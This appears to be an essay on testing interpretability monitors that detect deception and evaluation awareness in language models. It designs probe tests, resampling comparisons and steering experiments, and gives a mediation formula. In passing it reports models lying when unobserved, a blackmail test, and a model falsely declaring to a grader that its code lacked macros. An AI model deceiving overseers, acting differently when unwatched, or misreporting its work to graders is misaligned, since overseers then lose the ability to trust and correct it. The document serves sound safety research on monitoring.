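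A score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that internal readings connect the model's evaluation awareness to a specific choice it made. An AI judge assigns the score after an investigator has examined the transcript with interpretability tools, and the score is still an interpretation of recorded activity. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is reasonable, because suppression experiments like the one on Opus 4.6 can provide at least a rough estimate.

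### Testing a state monitor

A developer could start with examples that separate the state from whatever usually comes with it. For a deception monitor, four kinds of answer would distinguish three things that the probe might be reading:

| Type of answer | Probe reads the instruction to lie | Probe reads falsehood | Probe reads deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie the model was told to tell | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
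| A lie nobody asked for | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| A true answer despite an instruction to lie | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| An honest mistake | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

Lies that a model wasn't instructed to tell are the hardest to collect. Developers can create situations that give a model an incentive to lie, but they then need an independent way to check that a false answer wasn't just a mistake, such as asking the same question when the model has no incentive to lie.

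Comparing repeated runs of one prompt would remove differences in the input, as choice probability does for identical stimuli. Anthropic's method of cutting off a session and continuing it many times works well for this comparison. The activations at the cut are the same in every run, so the monitor's reading has to be taken during the reasoning that follows, before the model acts. If the reading is higher in the runs that end in deception, it reflects something about the model's decision and not just the prompt, though it could still be a by-product of that decision.

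Interventions can test for that. Developers would need to raise and lower the signal in several steps, because a single strong push would have given a misleading picture of the "unsafe and risky code" feature. The steps should mostly stay within the signal's normal range. Pushes along random directions should have little effect, and unrelated behaviour should stay the same.

A stricter test asks how much of a natural change in behaviour passes through the signal. Suppose that telling a model nobody is watching raises its rate of deceptive answers from 5% to 25%. The developer repeats the experiment while holding the signal at the value it has when the model believes someone is watching. The share of the effect that depends on the signal is

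$$M = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{held}}}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the normal rise in deception and $\Delta_{\text{held}}$ is the rise with the signal held fixed. If deception now rises only to 10%, $M$ is $1 - 5/20$, or 75%. If it still rises to 24%, $M$ is 5%, and the monitor is watching something that the model hardly needs in order to deceive.

A signal can matter even when $M$ is low, because later layers may compensate when the signal is held fixed. Developers should also use a second tool to check that the state itself has changed, as Anthropic did with the oracle in the blackmail test. They should then compare the results with the random baselines that Méloux and colleagues recommend.

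A monitor that passes these tests may fail them after the model's next round of training, so developers would have to repeat the tests for each new version. Training a model against a monitor can also weaken the monitor. Anthropic reports that it never used feature activity directly as a training signal for Mythos Preview, though it sometimes fixed problems in training that the features had revealed.

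The line of code about macros would be a good first case for the full set of tests. Anthropic already has the transcript and the verbalizer's descriptions, and anyone can check whether the false declaration appears in a new run. If suppressing the grader-related state removed the declaration but the model still used macros, that would be good evidence that the verbalizer had found a state that contributed to the deception.
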